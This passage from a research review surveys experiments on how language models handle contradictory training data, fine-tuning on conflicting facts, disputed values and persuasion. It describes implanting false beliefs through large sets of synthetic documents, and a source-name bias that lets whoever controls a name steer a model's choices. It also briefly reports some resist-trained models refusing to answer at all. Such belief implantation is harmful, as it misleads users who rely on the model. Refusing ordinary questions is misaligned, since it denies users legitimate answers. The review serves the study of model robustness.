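| Pythia-6.9B (Kim and colleagues) | Wrong capital | 5% | 78% |
| OLMo-7B (Kim and colleagues) | Wrong capital | 39% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Pandere and colleagues) | One sentence | 68% | 26% |
| | Passage | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (Pandere and colleagues) | One sentence | 65% | 22% |
| | Passage | 100% | 88% |
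| Gemma-3-4B (Pandere and colleagues) | One sentence | 87% | 37% |
| | Passage | 100% | 99% |

Tuning made these three models much less likely to accept a false sentence on its own, but they were almost as likely as before to accept a detailed false passage. Pandere and colleagues describe the added robustness as real but narrow.

The two studies differ in models, questions and tuning data. Kim and colleagues studied the effect of one instruction dataset, whereas Pandere and colleagues used the developers' released assistants, which had been through fuller post-training. Fouilhé and colleagues found effects in both directions within a single study. Post-training lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

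The length of the tuning may matter too. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured models repeatedly during instruction tuning. When Llama2-7B was trained on Tulu, the rate at which it followed a false context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35% while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The rate also rose and then fell for Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B.

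Their explanation relies on two kinds of training example. In some, the context contains a fact that isn't stored in the model's weights, such as which instrument someone called Emmy plays. In others, it repeats a fact that is already stored there, such as that Einstein played the violin. The first kind produces larger errors at the start, so it dominates early training, and the model learns to use the context. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, where using the weights also helps. This resembles the decay of copying in the small models, except that here the context and the weights agree.

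The result of comparing a model before and after tuning can therefore depend on when the tuning stopped. The reversal in Pythia and OLMo shows that later training can undo a preference formed in pretraining, but it does not show that instruction tuning generally makes models follow their prompts.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In the biographies, the correct value was always far more common than any particular wrong one, whereas in Krestnikov's mathematical problems, right and wrong solutions were equally common. A random error might be simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11, while a coherent one might be treating *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c* in every problem.

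The usual pairwise test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, makes a model trained on random errors look better than it is. If there are *n* equally likely errors, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution *n*/(*n* + 1) of the pair's probability, which is 83% for five errors. Krestnikov's alternative, the aggregate share, counts every wrong string the error generator could produce, so the same model scores 50%.

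For the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, the choice of measure made a big difference:

- The correct solution beat the single wrong one in 87.4% of pairs.
- It received 77.6% of the probability that the pair shared.
- Its aggregate share was 59.0%.

So the models favored the truth over random errors, but the pairwise measures overstated this preference three- to fourfold. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once with either a right or a wrong solution, the result was 59.4%.

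Smaller models had no such preference on the main corpus. Their aggregate shares were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% at 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. A model that is bad at arithmetic spreads probability over wrong answers whatever its training data, so these low shares don't mean that the smaller models preferred errors. A 3.5-million-parameter model that Krestnikov trained only on correct solutions had an aggregate share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

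Against coherent errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. On the main corpus it was more probable than the false one in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and this was below half only because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes a string more probable. With coherent errors, whichever kind of solution was more common in the training text was usually more probable. In the smallest model, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Pairwise scoring is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

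Random errors were easier to overcome. When the corpus had four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's aggregate share at 86 million parameters was 36.1%, well above the 20% that frequency matching predicts.

### Predictable errors and the compression account

Krestnikov's experiments began from the idea that training might favour whatever allows the shortest description of the corpus, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Correct mathematics follows from a few rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A coherent false rule, however, is about as short as the true one. On this account, training favours true statements only when the false alternatives are harder to compress.

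The results above fit this account, but two further tests do not. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten and assigned them to problems at random. Recording which of ten rules applies takes an extra 3.3 bits per problem, so the model should have favored the correct solutions more. Pairwise accuracy rose to about 90%, but the correct solutions' aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other test, the false system needed 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the single wrong one rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its aggregate share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both tests, the apparent improvement came from the model spreading probability over more wrong answers.

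In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push this preference below chance, and that the effect appears at every model size. Krestnikov now treats compression as a possible interpretation, not something the experiments measured.

The false system with a single constant is also a simple, consistent rule, yet models still assigned the correct solution between 55.6% and 63.0% of the probability when the two were compared. Models evidently give some coherent false rules less probability than the correct solution, and nobody knows which property of the rule determines this.

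Predictability may explain more than length does. In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how one was chosen for each problem. In the random version, the model could not predict the choice. In the "learnable" version, the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, the answer might be 7 too high whenever that digit was 3. These tests used larger models, and the test problems were not in the training data.

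| Aggregate share of the correct answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Coherent errors (one rule) | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable errors | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models only partly learned, the share was close to 49%. When the choice depended on a sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned, the share returned to about 55%.

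At 474 million parameters, the model trained on learnable errors still favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer its corpus would have used, giving it 65.1% of the probability shared between the two. The correct answer's share across all the answers was low because the other wrong answers also received probability. The model may have moved towards the false system, or its arithmetic may have become less certain. Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, partly because the random and learnable corpora contained different problems.

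The table also shows the contrast between random and coherent errors in models up to 35 times as large as the original one. The contrast may depend on the architecture, though. The models in the table use Qwen3's design, and a GPT-2 model about the size of the smallest one had a share of only 51.2% against random errors.

Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either with random substitutes or with the same substitute each time. Models chose the original name over a consistent substitute in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not favour the original. Random substitution gave no usable result because there were too many possible names to count.

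Falsehoods in real text also have to fit with other knowledge. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a coherent error against another area of mathematics, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. A directory that lists every pool an hour late might similarly have less influence on a model if other pages mentioned people swimming after the listed closing time. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share for this version, so part of the gain may be another scoring artefact.

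### Stored answers and trust in the prompt

The slips in the biographies barely changed the model's stored answers, but they did change how much it relied on a paragraph in its prompt. Krestnikov's rival solutions changed the stored answers, but none of the prompts contained an argument for one side, so the experiment didn't measure this reliance.

Krestnikov's pairwise comparisons are suited to measuring firmness, which is an answer's lead over one particular rival, even though they mislead about the truth. A 77.6% share against a single random error is a lead of about 1.2 in log-odds. The lead is roughly zero against a coherent error, and it was at least 5.8 in the biographies. A model that has absorbed a consistent falsehood therefore has almost no lead to protect it when a user repeats that falsehood. The user's success also depends on how strongly the claim pushes the model, and in theory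 that push is weaker when the claim repeats a common error.

The location of the contradictions may also matter. They were within documents in Kim and colleagues' biographies and between separate solutions in Krestnikov's corpus. A corpus with both kinds could lower both firmness and the push, but neither study tested one. The rival claims in both studies also lacked identifiable sources, unlike claims on real websites and in guidebooks.

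## Fine-tuning on conflicting facts

The small models in the last section were trained on contradictory data from the start. Developers more often add documents to a model that has already learned many facts, and the new documents may contradict one another or what the model learned earlier. Experiments on both kinds of conflict show which claim the model favors after the extra training, but fewer show how easily a user could then change its answer.

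### Two biographies of the same person

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 1,000 invented people. Each had two biographies that disagreed about birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. The two also differed in style, for example a newspaper article and a novel. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on five differently worded copies of each biography, so the conflicting claims were equally common. They then tested the model on short, plain statements of both claims and counted how often it gave the first style's claim the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

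| Styles compared | First style's claim more probable |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper vs novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report vs novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper vs social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report vs social media | 59.1% |
| Good vs poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper vs scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media vs novel | 50.2% |

The model favored newspapers over novels even though it was trained on equal numbers of documents from each. It still favored newspapers by 64.8% when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't simply matching the style of the test. The preference varied by type of fact, with the model favoring newspapers on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers.

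In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. It also ranged from 57.2% to 77.3% across two English and two Chinese models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

These scores record which claim the model favours, but not by how much. A model could favour the newspaper's claim 64% of the time by margins so small that one contrary sentence in a prompt would overturn them. When Li and colleagues trained on one style at a time, with no conflict, the model learned the formal texts faster and ended up more accurate on them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from formal prose being easier to learn from, rather than from any judgment about sources.

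### How a source gains an advantage

Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, they added biographies with no named source, most of which supported group A's version. For the remaining people, the model was trained on only one biography from each group.

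When the two groups had equal backing, the model had almost no preference between their claims about the remaining people. As more of the backing went to group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's claims about those people too, although no other document supported them. The same thing happened when every biography cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

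The method also changed the preference that the model already had. When other documents agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the score moved close to 50%, and when they agreed with the novels nine times as often, the preference reversed. This shows that agreement with other documents can create or remove a preference for a style, but not that pretraining created the original preference this way, because the researchers only manipulated the fine-tuning data.

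Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found a similar effect with direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of products each, rewarding the models for choosing the product that better met a shopper's requirements. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, and a target shop had the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. The researchers then had the models choose between products that met the requirements equally well. They repeated the procedure with Amazon as the target against three real competitors.

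| Target had the better product in | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of training pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of training pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of training pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The better product won in every training pair, so the models could have chosen correctly by comparing products alone, but they also used the shop's name. The name seems to have been one of several influences. It wasn't a strict tie-breaker, because that would have pushed the choice close to 100% when the products were equal.

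The prompt includes the shop's name at test time, so this training gave anyone who controls the name a way to steer the model's choice. Finished models also prefer some sources over others. But choosing a product differs from answering a factual question, and Song and colleagues did not test whether a favoured source could make a model abandon an answer.

### Repeating a falsehood

In those experiments, the model started with no information about the invented people or shops. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, instead tried to displace facts that models had already learned, such as that hockey players hit a puck. They wrote true and false versions of 52 facts as encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, social media and academic prose. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on only this material, with false versions making up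 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of it.

The table gives the share of false answers across all model sizes. It also gives the average log-odds lead of the correct answer in the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter model.

| False share of the new text | False answers | Lead of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
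| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%.)

The old knowledge seems to have had some influence when the new text was evenly split between true and false versions, since most answers did not become false at 50%. The average lead in that row is still negative, which a minority of strongly reversed facts could explain, and individual facts did differ widely. At 90%, a model that only matched the frequencies in the new text would have a lead of −2.2. The measured lead was −4.5, so the model favored the false versions much more strongly than their frequency would predict.

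Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces a fact rather than just making the model uncertain. Part of their evidence is that the share of "ambiguous" answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. This is weak support, because an answer counted as ambiguous when it matched neither version. A model split evenly between "puck" and "ball" would still give one or the other each time, so none of its answers would be ambiguous. The log-odds are better evidence, because a lead of −7.3 means the model strongly favors the wrong answer.

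Leads stayed flat and then changed abruptly, with a visible shift after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps when all of the new text was false. At up to 300 steps, the models gave fluent justifications for their false answers, for instance that helium has four protons. After 1,000 steps they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell much further than after similar training on true text. Because the models were damaged in other ways by that point, their false answers are a poor guide to how an undamaged model would retain a falsehood.

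Editing activations could partly undo the change. Replacing the model's activations at a single late layer with those from the original model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of the cases where the model had come to prefer the false answer. The edit had less effect when the model preferred the false answer more strongly.

### Damage to unrelated facts

A contradictory update can also make a model forget unrelated facts. For *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones. When the new facts were compatible with the earlier ones, the smallest model still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. Updating only neurons that earlier training had used little kept this figure above 98%.

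In the contradictory version, the researchers taught the models the 2,000 facts and the 1,000 new ones, then trained them on statements that contradicted the new ones. Although the contradictions were unrelated to the original 2,000 facts, accuracy on those facts fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Limiting the update to little-used neurons no longer protected the original facts. This version had one more stage of training than the compatible version, but the compatible stage lowered the smallest model's accuracy by only about seven percentage points, too little to explain the fall.

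Learning contradictory facts may make a model lose unrelated ones because it takes more training. The model has to reverse an existing preference for the old answer, whereas for a new fact it only has to build a preference. With all the weights free to change, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn compatible ones. But Clemente and colleagues also ran both versions with identical settings using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The models then learned fewer of the contradictory facts and still lost the unrelated ones, so extra training can't be the whole explanation.

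The form of the training text also matters a great deal. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. Most of the facts contradicted general knowledge, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled. One version of the model trained on the same sentence in two fixed formats. Another trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what is normally true. After the twentieth fact, the first version answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen correctly, and the second answered 46%.

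In a follow-up, the researchers taught a model one fact, then ten more, and tested it on the first.

| | Ten later facts: repeated sentence | Ten later facts: varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fact: repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The variety of the later training preserved the first fact. How the model had learned that fact made no clear difference. Both versions taught the same facts, so they contradicted general knowledge to the same degree, but one did far more damage than the other.

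This offers an alternative explanation for some of the destruction that Clemente and colleagues found. They trained on short factual statements, which may have made every update more harmful than necessary. It doesn't explain why their contradictory statements did more harm than their compatible ones, because both kinds were short. Neither study tested how much of that difference remains when both kinds of update are written as varied examples.

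Earlier facts may also not be entirely lost. In 54 cases, training on repeated sentences left the model unable to answer any question about an earlier fact. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability the model still assigned to a plain statement of that fact, and a median of 69% of the original increase remained. A hint in the prompt might therefore bring the answer back, though they did not try this.

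They did compare training on a fact with stating it in the prompt. Under lenient marking, the untrained model answered 91% of questions correctly when the prompt included the fact, and 4% when it didn't. Prompting was a very effective way to steer the model on an isolated fact, even one that contradicts common knowledge.

### Implanted facts under challenge

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model keeps asserting an implanted fact when challenged, which a single true-or-false answer doesn't reveal. The paper uses "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, judged by whether the model applies it in related tasks, whether it withstands challenge, and whether the model's activations resemble those for true statements.

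Their main method begins with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. Another model turns this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and research papers, and the researchers fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, which no earlier document contradicted
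- false versions of recent events that the training data did cover, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The challenges were fairly tough. In one, the model was told in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a passage containing the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

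Most of the claims survived all three, and the models often defended them by citing details from the invented documents. The egregious claims were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage. By contrast, when claims were introduced through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the model used them in practical tasks but often dropped them in debate.

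Longer reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The contrast between the four kinds suggests that contradicting some training documents is not much of an obstacle to implanting a false belief. The false golf story contradicted what the model had read and still held up when challenged. The inverse cube law conflicts with a great deal of connected knowledge, including the orbits of the planets, and a challenger can use any of these conflicts to argue against it. Krestnikov's smallest model likewise did better against a false rule when the rule conflicted with other parts of mathematics.

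Training also replaced the true answer more thoroughly when the original model already gave the false claim a higher probability. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with multiple-choice questions and found that it explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. If contradictory sources leave a model less certain of the true answer, as frequency matching predicts, they should also make it easier to retrain. But the evidence is a correlation across 24 claims, and plausible claims differ from absurd ones in more than their starting probability.

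### Do sources and warnings matter?

The apparent credibility of the documents had no strong effect. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removed them altogether, and the claims took hold about equally well. Even a notice at the top of every document stating that it was false made little difference, except for the egregious claims. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claims were true did prevent them from taking hold.

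This seems to contradict the newspaper experiments, but the training data differed. In Li and colleagues' data, sources disagreed, and the name of the newspaper helped to predict which claim would follow. Slocum's documents about a claim all agreed. A model could predict their content equally well whoever the author was, so training did not reward linking the claim to a particular kind of source. Contradiction may therefore be what makes source information useful to a model. No experiment has tested this by adding documents that contradict Slocum's.

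### Do extreme answers move more?

Some measurements seem to contradict the idea that firm answers resist retraining. They come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. After Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on three egregious falsehoods, the probe estimates for related statements changed most when they had started near 0 or 1. Low estimates tended to rise and high ones to fall. The rank correlation between the starting estimate and the change averaged −0.67 for statements that the falsehood made more likely, and −0.39 for their negations.

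Much of this could be arithmetic. The change is the final reading minus the starting one, so an unusually high starting reading makes a fall more likely, and a reading near 1 has almost no room to rise. If the readings before and after training had the same spread but were unrelated, the starting reading and the change would still have a correlation of about −0.7. Noise in the probe doesn't fully explain the trend, since unrelated control statements didn't show it. But some of the movement is what successful training should produce, because a statement that follows from the falsehood should rise if it starts low.

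The probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements also moved closer together, by an average of 0.15 in the larger model. Training on mathematics text narrowed the gap by 0.13, while training on two collections of ordinary dialogue left it almost unchanged. A change of subject evidently can cause much of the narrowing seen with false documents. The probe also doesn't measure the model's answers, so these results don't show that a model would give up its firmest answers more readily when challenged.

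### Does the later claim win?

The order of the training documents may also matter. If most of the early text about a swimming pool gives the time as five o'clock and most of the later text gives it as six, the model might answer six just because that claim came last.

Models retain information about the order in which they were trained on facts. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different people with invented names. A probe distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on. Training on an early set again moved it to the recent end of the ordering. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With some extra training, the model's own answers identified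 which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy.

So the information a model would need to favour the newest claim is present. The result doesn't show whether models use it that way, because the six sets never contradicted one another.

In other experiments the later claim had an advantage, but these don't separate the effect of order from that of quantity. A model changed "puck" to "ball" when the last stage of training contained mostly false text, and Clemente and colleagues' models learned the contradictory facts when they trained on those alone for long enough. The earlier claim got less than an equal share of the final stage in both cases. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, the fine-tuning data contained both answers and neither took a clear lead. Each was among the model's two most probable answers in roughly three-quarters or more of the tests. O'Neill and colleagues found that later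 training weakened even earlier facts that it did not contradict, so a later claim could win because the model forgot the earlier one, without having compared the two.

Models don't always prefer newer facts about the world either. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on facts that had changed, keeping only cases where the model could give the newer answer when the prompt included a cue about time. The models still preferred the older answer in 4.1% to 10.3% of those cases. But a newer fact doesn't necessarily come later in training, because a pretraining corpus usually mixes documents of different ages. An older fact has also had longer to accumulate mentions.

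A clean test would train one copy of a model on claim A and then B, a second on B and then A, and a third on both shuffled together, with the same number of documents throughout. Training each copy further on unrelated text would show whether any advantage for the later claim lasts.

### From retraining to persuasion

These experiments suggest that further training has strong effects that are hard to limit to the intended facts. It can make a model keep a false answer through a four-turn debate, but training on a few dozen contradictory sentences can also make the model lose answers to questions it wasn't meant to affect. A developer who wants to correct one fact has good reason to use varied documents, mix in ordinary text, and check unrelated knowledge afterwards.

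These experiments provide much less evidence about persuasion. The tests of rival biographies, repeated falsehoods and contradictory updates did not put a rival claim in the prompt, so they offer evidence about how firmly models hold an answer but not about how they respond when challenged. Slocum and colleagues did argue with their models, but had trained them on documents that all took the same side. None of these studies fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents that agree and another on documents that conflict, then gave both the same argument.

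In theory, the copy trained on conflicting documents should start with a smaller lead. It is an open question whether the argument would also push that copy further. The answer may depend on whether each document contradicted itself, as in Kim and colleagues' retraining, or the documents contradicted only one another, as the rival biographies did.

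## Fine-tuning on disputed values and on persuasion

Most of the fine-tuning experiments on facts stopped once the model had learned the new claim. Experiments on disputed values and on persuasion also test whether the fine-tuned model follows an instruction to take the other side, or changes its position when given an opposing argument. Several compare one-sided training data with data that contains both sides.

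Contradictions in training data can be unlabelled or labelled. Suppose half of a model's training examples recommend opening a pool on Sundays and half recommend closing it. If nothing in an example predicts which recommendation follows, the contradiction is unlabelled, and the model can learn only the proportions. If prompts asking for the swimmers' view lead to opening and prompts asking for the staff's view lead to closing, the contradiction is labelled, and the model can learn when to give each answer. A label may indicate which answer the user wants, as in this example, or which of two speakers is right.

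### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues began with one-sided data. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. The questions are based on six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. Each dimension has two poles, such as individualism and collectivism, and each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each pole. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

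For each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes 12 runs. They did this with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama-3.1. They left every question about work or family out of the training data so that they could test the models on new topics. There were three tests:

- Default: the model chooses an action, and the prompt mentions no viewpoint.
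- Steerability: the model must follow both poles when told to.
- Recognition: the prompt describes one pole and asks which action matches it, whatever the model's own preference. A question counts only if the model is right about both poles.

These are the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last row shows the effect of a later repair.

| | Default on the trained side | Steerable | Recognises both sides |
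| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because it is averaged over training runs towards both poles. Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of the 1,300 to 1,500 training updates. The results for work and family, which the models had not trained on, were almost identical to the rest, so the models had learned a general preference, such as one for individualism.

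Gentle training can evidently give a model a strong default and still leave it able to take the other side. With DPO, the trained side became the default at every value of β, but steerability stayed above 80% at the gentlest setting (β = 0.5) and fell below 25% at the strongest (β = 20).

### Has the model forgotten the other side?

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify the action the instruction calls for, or because it identifies the action but takes its default one anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that where steering failed, recognition had usually failed too, and they attribute only a small share of the loss to refusal.

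The scores could also mean that the trained models can still tell the two sides apart but have stopped using the prompt's description when answering multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions, since each question requires two correct answers. The trained models passed on only 11%, which means they usually chose the same action whichever side the prompt described.

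Their free-text answers support this. Another model rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 means the answer fully follows the instruction and 4 means the answer ignores it. When the instruction opposed the trained side, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 updates. By then the models could follow both instructions on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions, but their free-text answers still leaned towards the side they had been told to take.

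A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steering. Dierking and colleagues took political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, the model passed the recognition test on 13% of them but could follow instructions to adopt each group's view on 46%, so it could be steered on many questions where it failed the recognition test. Training it towards one group's views raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%.

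### Restoring the other side

To repair the Llama-3.1 models, Dierking and colleagues trained them further on the recognition task alone. Each question appeared twice, once with a description of each pole, and the correct action changed with the description. This is a case of labelled contradiction, because the same question has opposite right answers and the prompt indicates which applies. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both passed 90%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side.

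The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the other side's position hard to elicit without erasing it. But the recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, so some of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks. The repair also had side effects. In one of the 12 runs, the trained side's share of the default fell to 35%, and in another, only 21% of the free-text answers were usable. On the political questions, steerability rose to 66%, well above its level before any fine-tuning.

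### When annotators disagree

One set of RLHF runs comes closest to a direct test of contradictory preferences. Each reward model learned from one comparison per training question. In the unanimous version, every comparison favoured the trained side, while in the other two, a random 25% and 45% of comparisons were reversed. The contradiction is unlabelled, since nothing about a question indicates whether its preference is reversed.

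| Comparisons favouring the trained side | Default on the trained side, β = 5 | Default on the trained side, β = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Reversing a quarter of the training preferences made no difference under strong optimization. The reward models learned the majority's value as a general rule and scored its side higher on 83% to 100% of new questions, depending on the dimension. The reversals followed no pattern, so they were much harder to learn than the rule. Krestnikov's largest models similarly favoured correct mathematics over random errors.

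With a 55 to 45 split, the reward models gave the majority's answer the higher reward on 42% to 85% of new questions, or about two-thirds on average. The typical gap between the two rewards was 0.01 or less, compared with 0.2 for an exact fit. But at β = 1,000, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, even when the gap is only 0.01. If training reached that optimum, the model would strongly favor one answer on most questions, and the majority's answer on about two-thirds of them, which is close to the 70% that Dierking and colleagues measured. The other 30% is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided, because it may favor the minority's answer to those questions just as strongly.

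It is unclear whether disagreement preserved steerability or only slowed its loss. For the runs with reversed preferences, Dierking and colleagues discuss only the default; they chart steerability but give no figures for it and draw no conclusion. The unanimous runs give mixed evidence. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell at every β and fell faster when β was larger, so a weaker preference signal might slow the loss. In free text, the loss depended instead on the length of training. Models trained at β = 10 ended with a rating of 4.31, below the 5.38 of those trained at β = 1,000, which gives no reason to expect a weaker signal to protect steerability.

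Each setting also had only one run, and most of the RLHF models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice scores leave out most of what those models might have written. The best-supported conclusion is that near-even disagreement weakens the takeover of the default, while a 75-to-25 split doesn't.

### Setting the mix of views directly

If optimization can turn a three-to-one majority into near-unanimity, collecting varied preferences won't be enough to keep several views in a model. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose the mix themselves. To RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, they add a second one, for any mismatch between the views the model expresses and a target distribution. With two views, they show that as β grows without limit, the odds between the views approach

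target odds × exp(η × reward gap),

where η grows as developers loosen the new penalty, and the reward gap is between the best-scoring answers on each side. With an even target, a gap of 0.2 and η at 1, the odds settle at 1.22, or 55 to 45. Ordinary RLHF with the same gap would eventually give one view all the probability.

The practical version is stance-distribution matching. One model judges whether a question bears on the chosen dimension, another rates each answer from 1 to 7, and training moves the distribution of ratings towards the target. In two small runs, the researchers set a target on one dimension while rewarding only one pole of a second dimension. The KL divergence between the ratings and the target (zero for identical distributions) fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. On the second dimension, the rewarded pole's share still rose, from 43%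 to 97% and from 82% to 91%.

The method pools ratings across questions, so a model could meet an even target by taking one side on half the questions and the opposite side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether these models were easier to steer, and the objective does not guarantee that they are.

### Training a model to resist and to yield

Factual disputes, unlike disputes over cultural values, usually have a correct answer, so an answer key can supply the label. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used this to train models on arguments.

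Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, starts with conversations about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each turn, a model writes several replies under different prompts, such as instructions to argue from logic, appeal to emotion, or be receptive or resistant. The other model responds to each reply, so a single question produces a tree of conversations up to four turns long. A reply scores one point if its answer is correct, plus one for every correct answer further down its branch.

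A training pair consists of two replies to the same message that give different answers, and the higher-scoring reply is the preferred one. The preferred reply tends to resist when the model was right and its partner wrong, and to yield when the partner was right. Resisting examples were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to make the two kinds equal in number. They then trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to yield.

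The test used new conversations, half with a false challenge to a correct answer and half with a true correction of a wrong one. Each cell gives the share of false challenges the model resisted, then the share of true corrections it accepted.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accept only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
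| Resist only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Both | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Training only to resist cut the acceptance of true corrections by more than half in every model. It didn't make the 70B model more resistant, and some of those runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. Training only to accept did less damage, but it raised acceptance only in the 70B model. Balanced training greatly improved resistance in all three models. It also raised acceptance slightly in the two Llama models but lowered it by about six percentage points in Mistral-7B.

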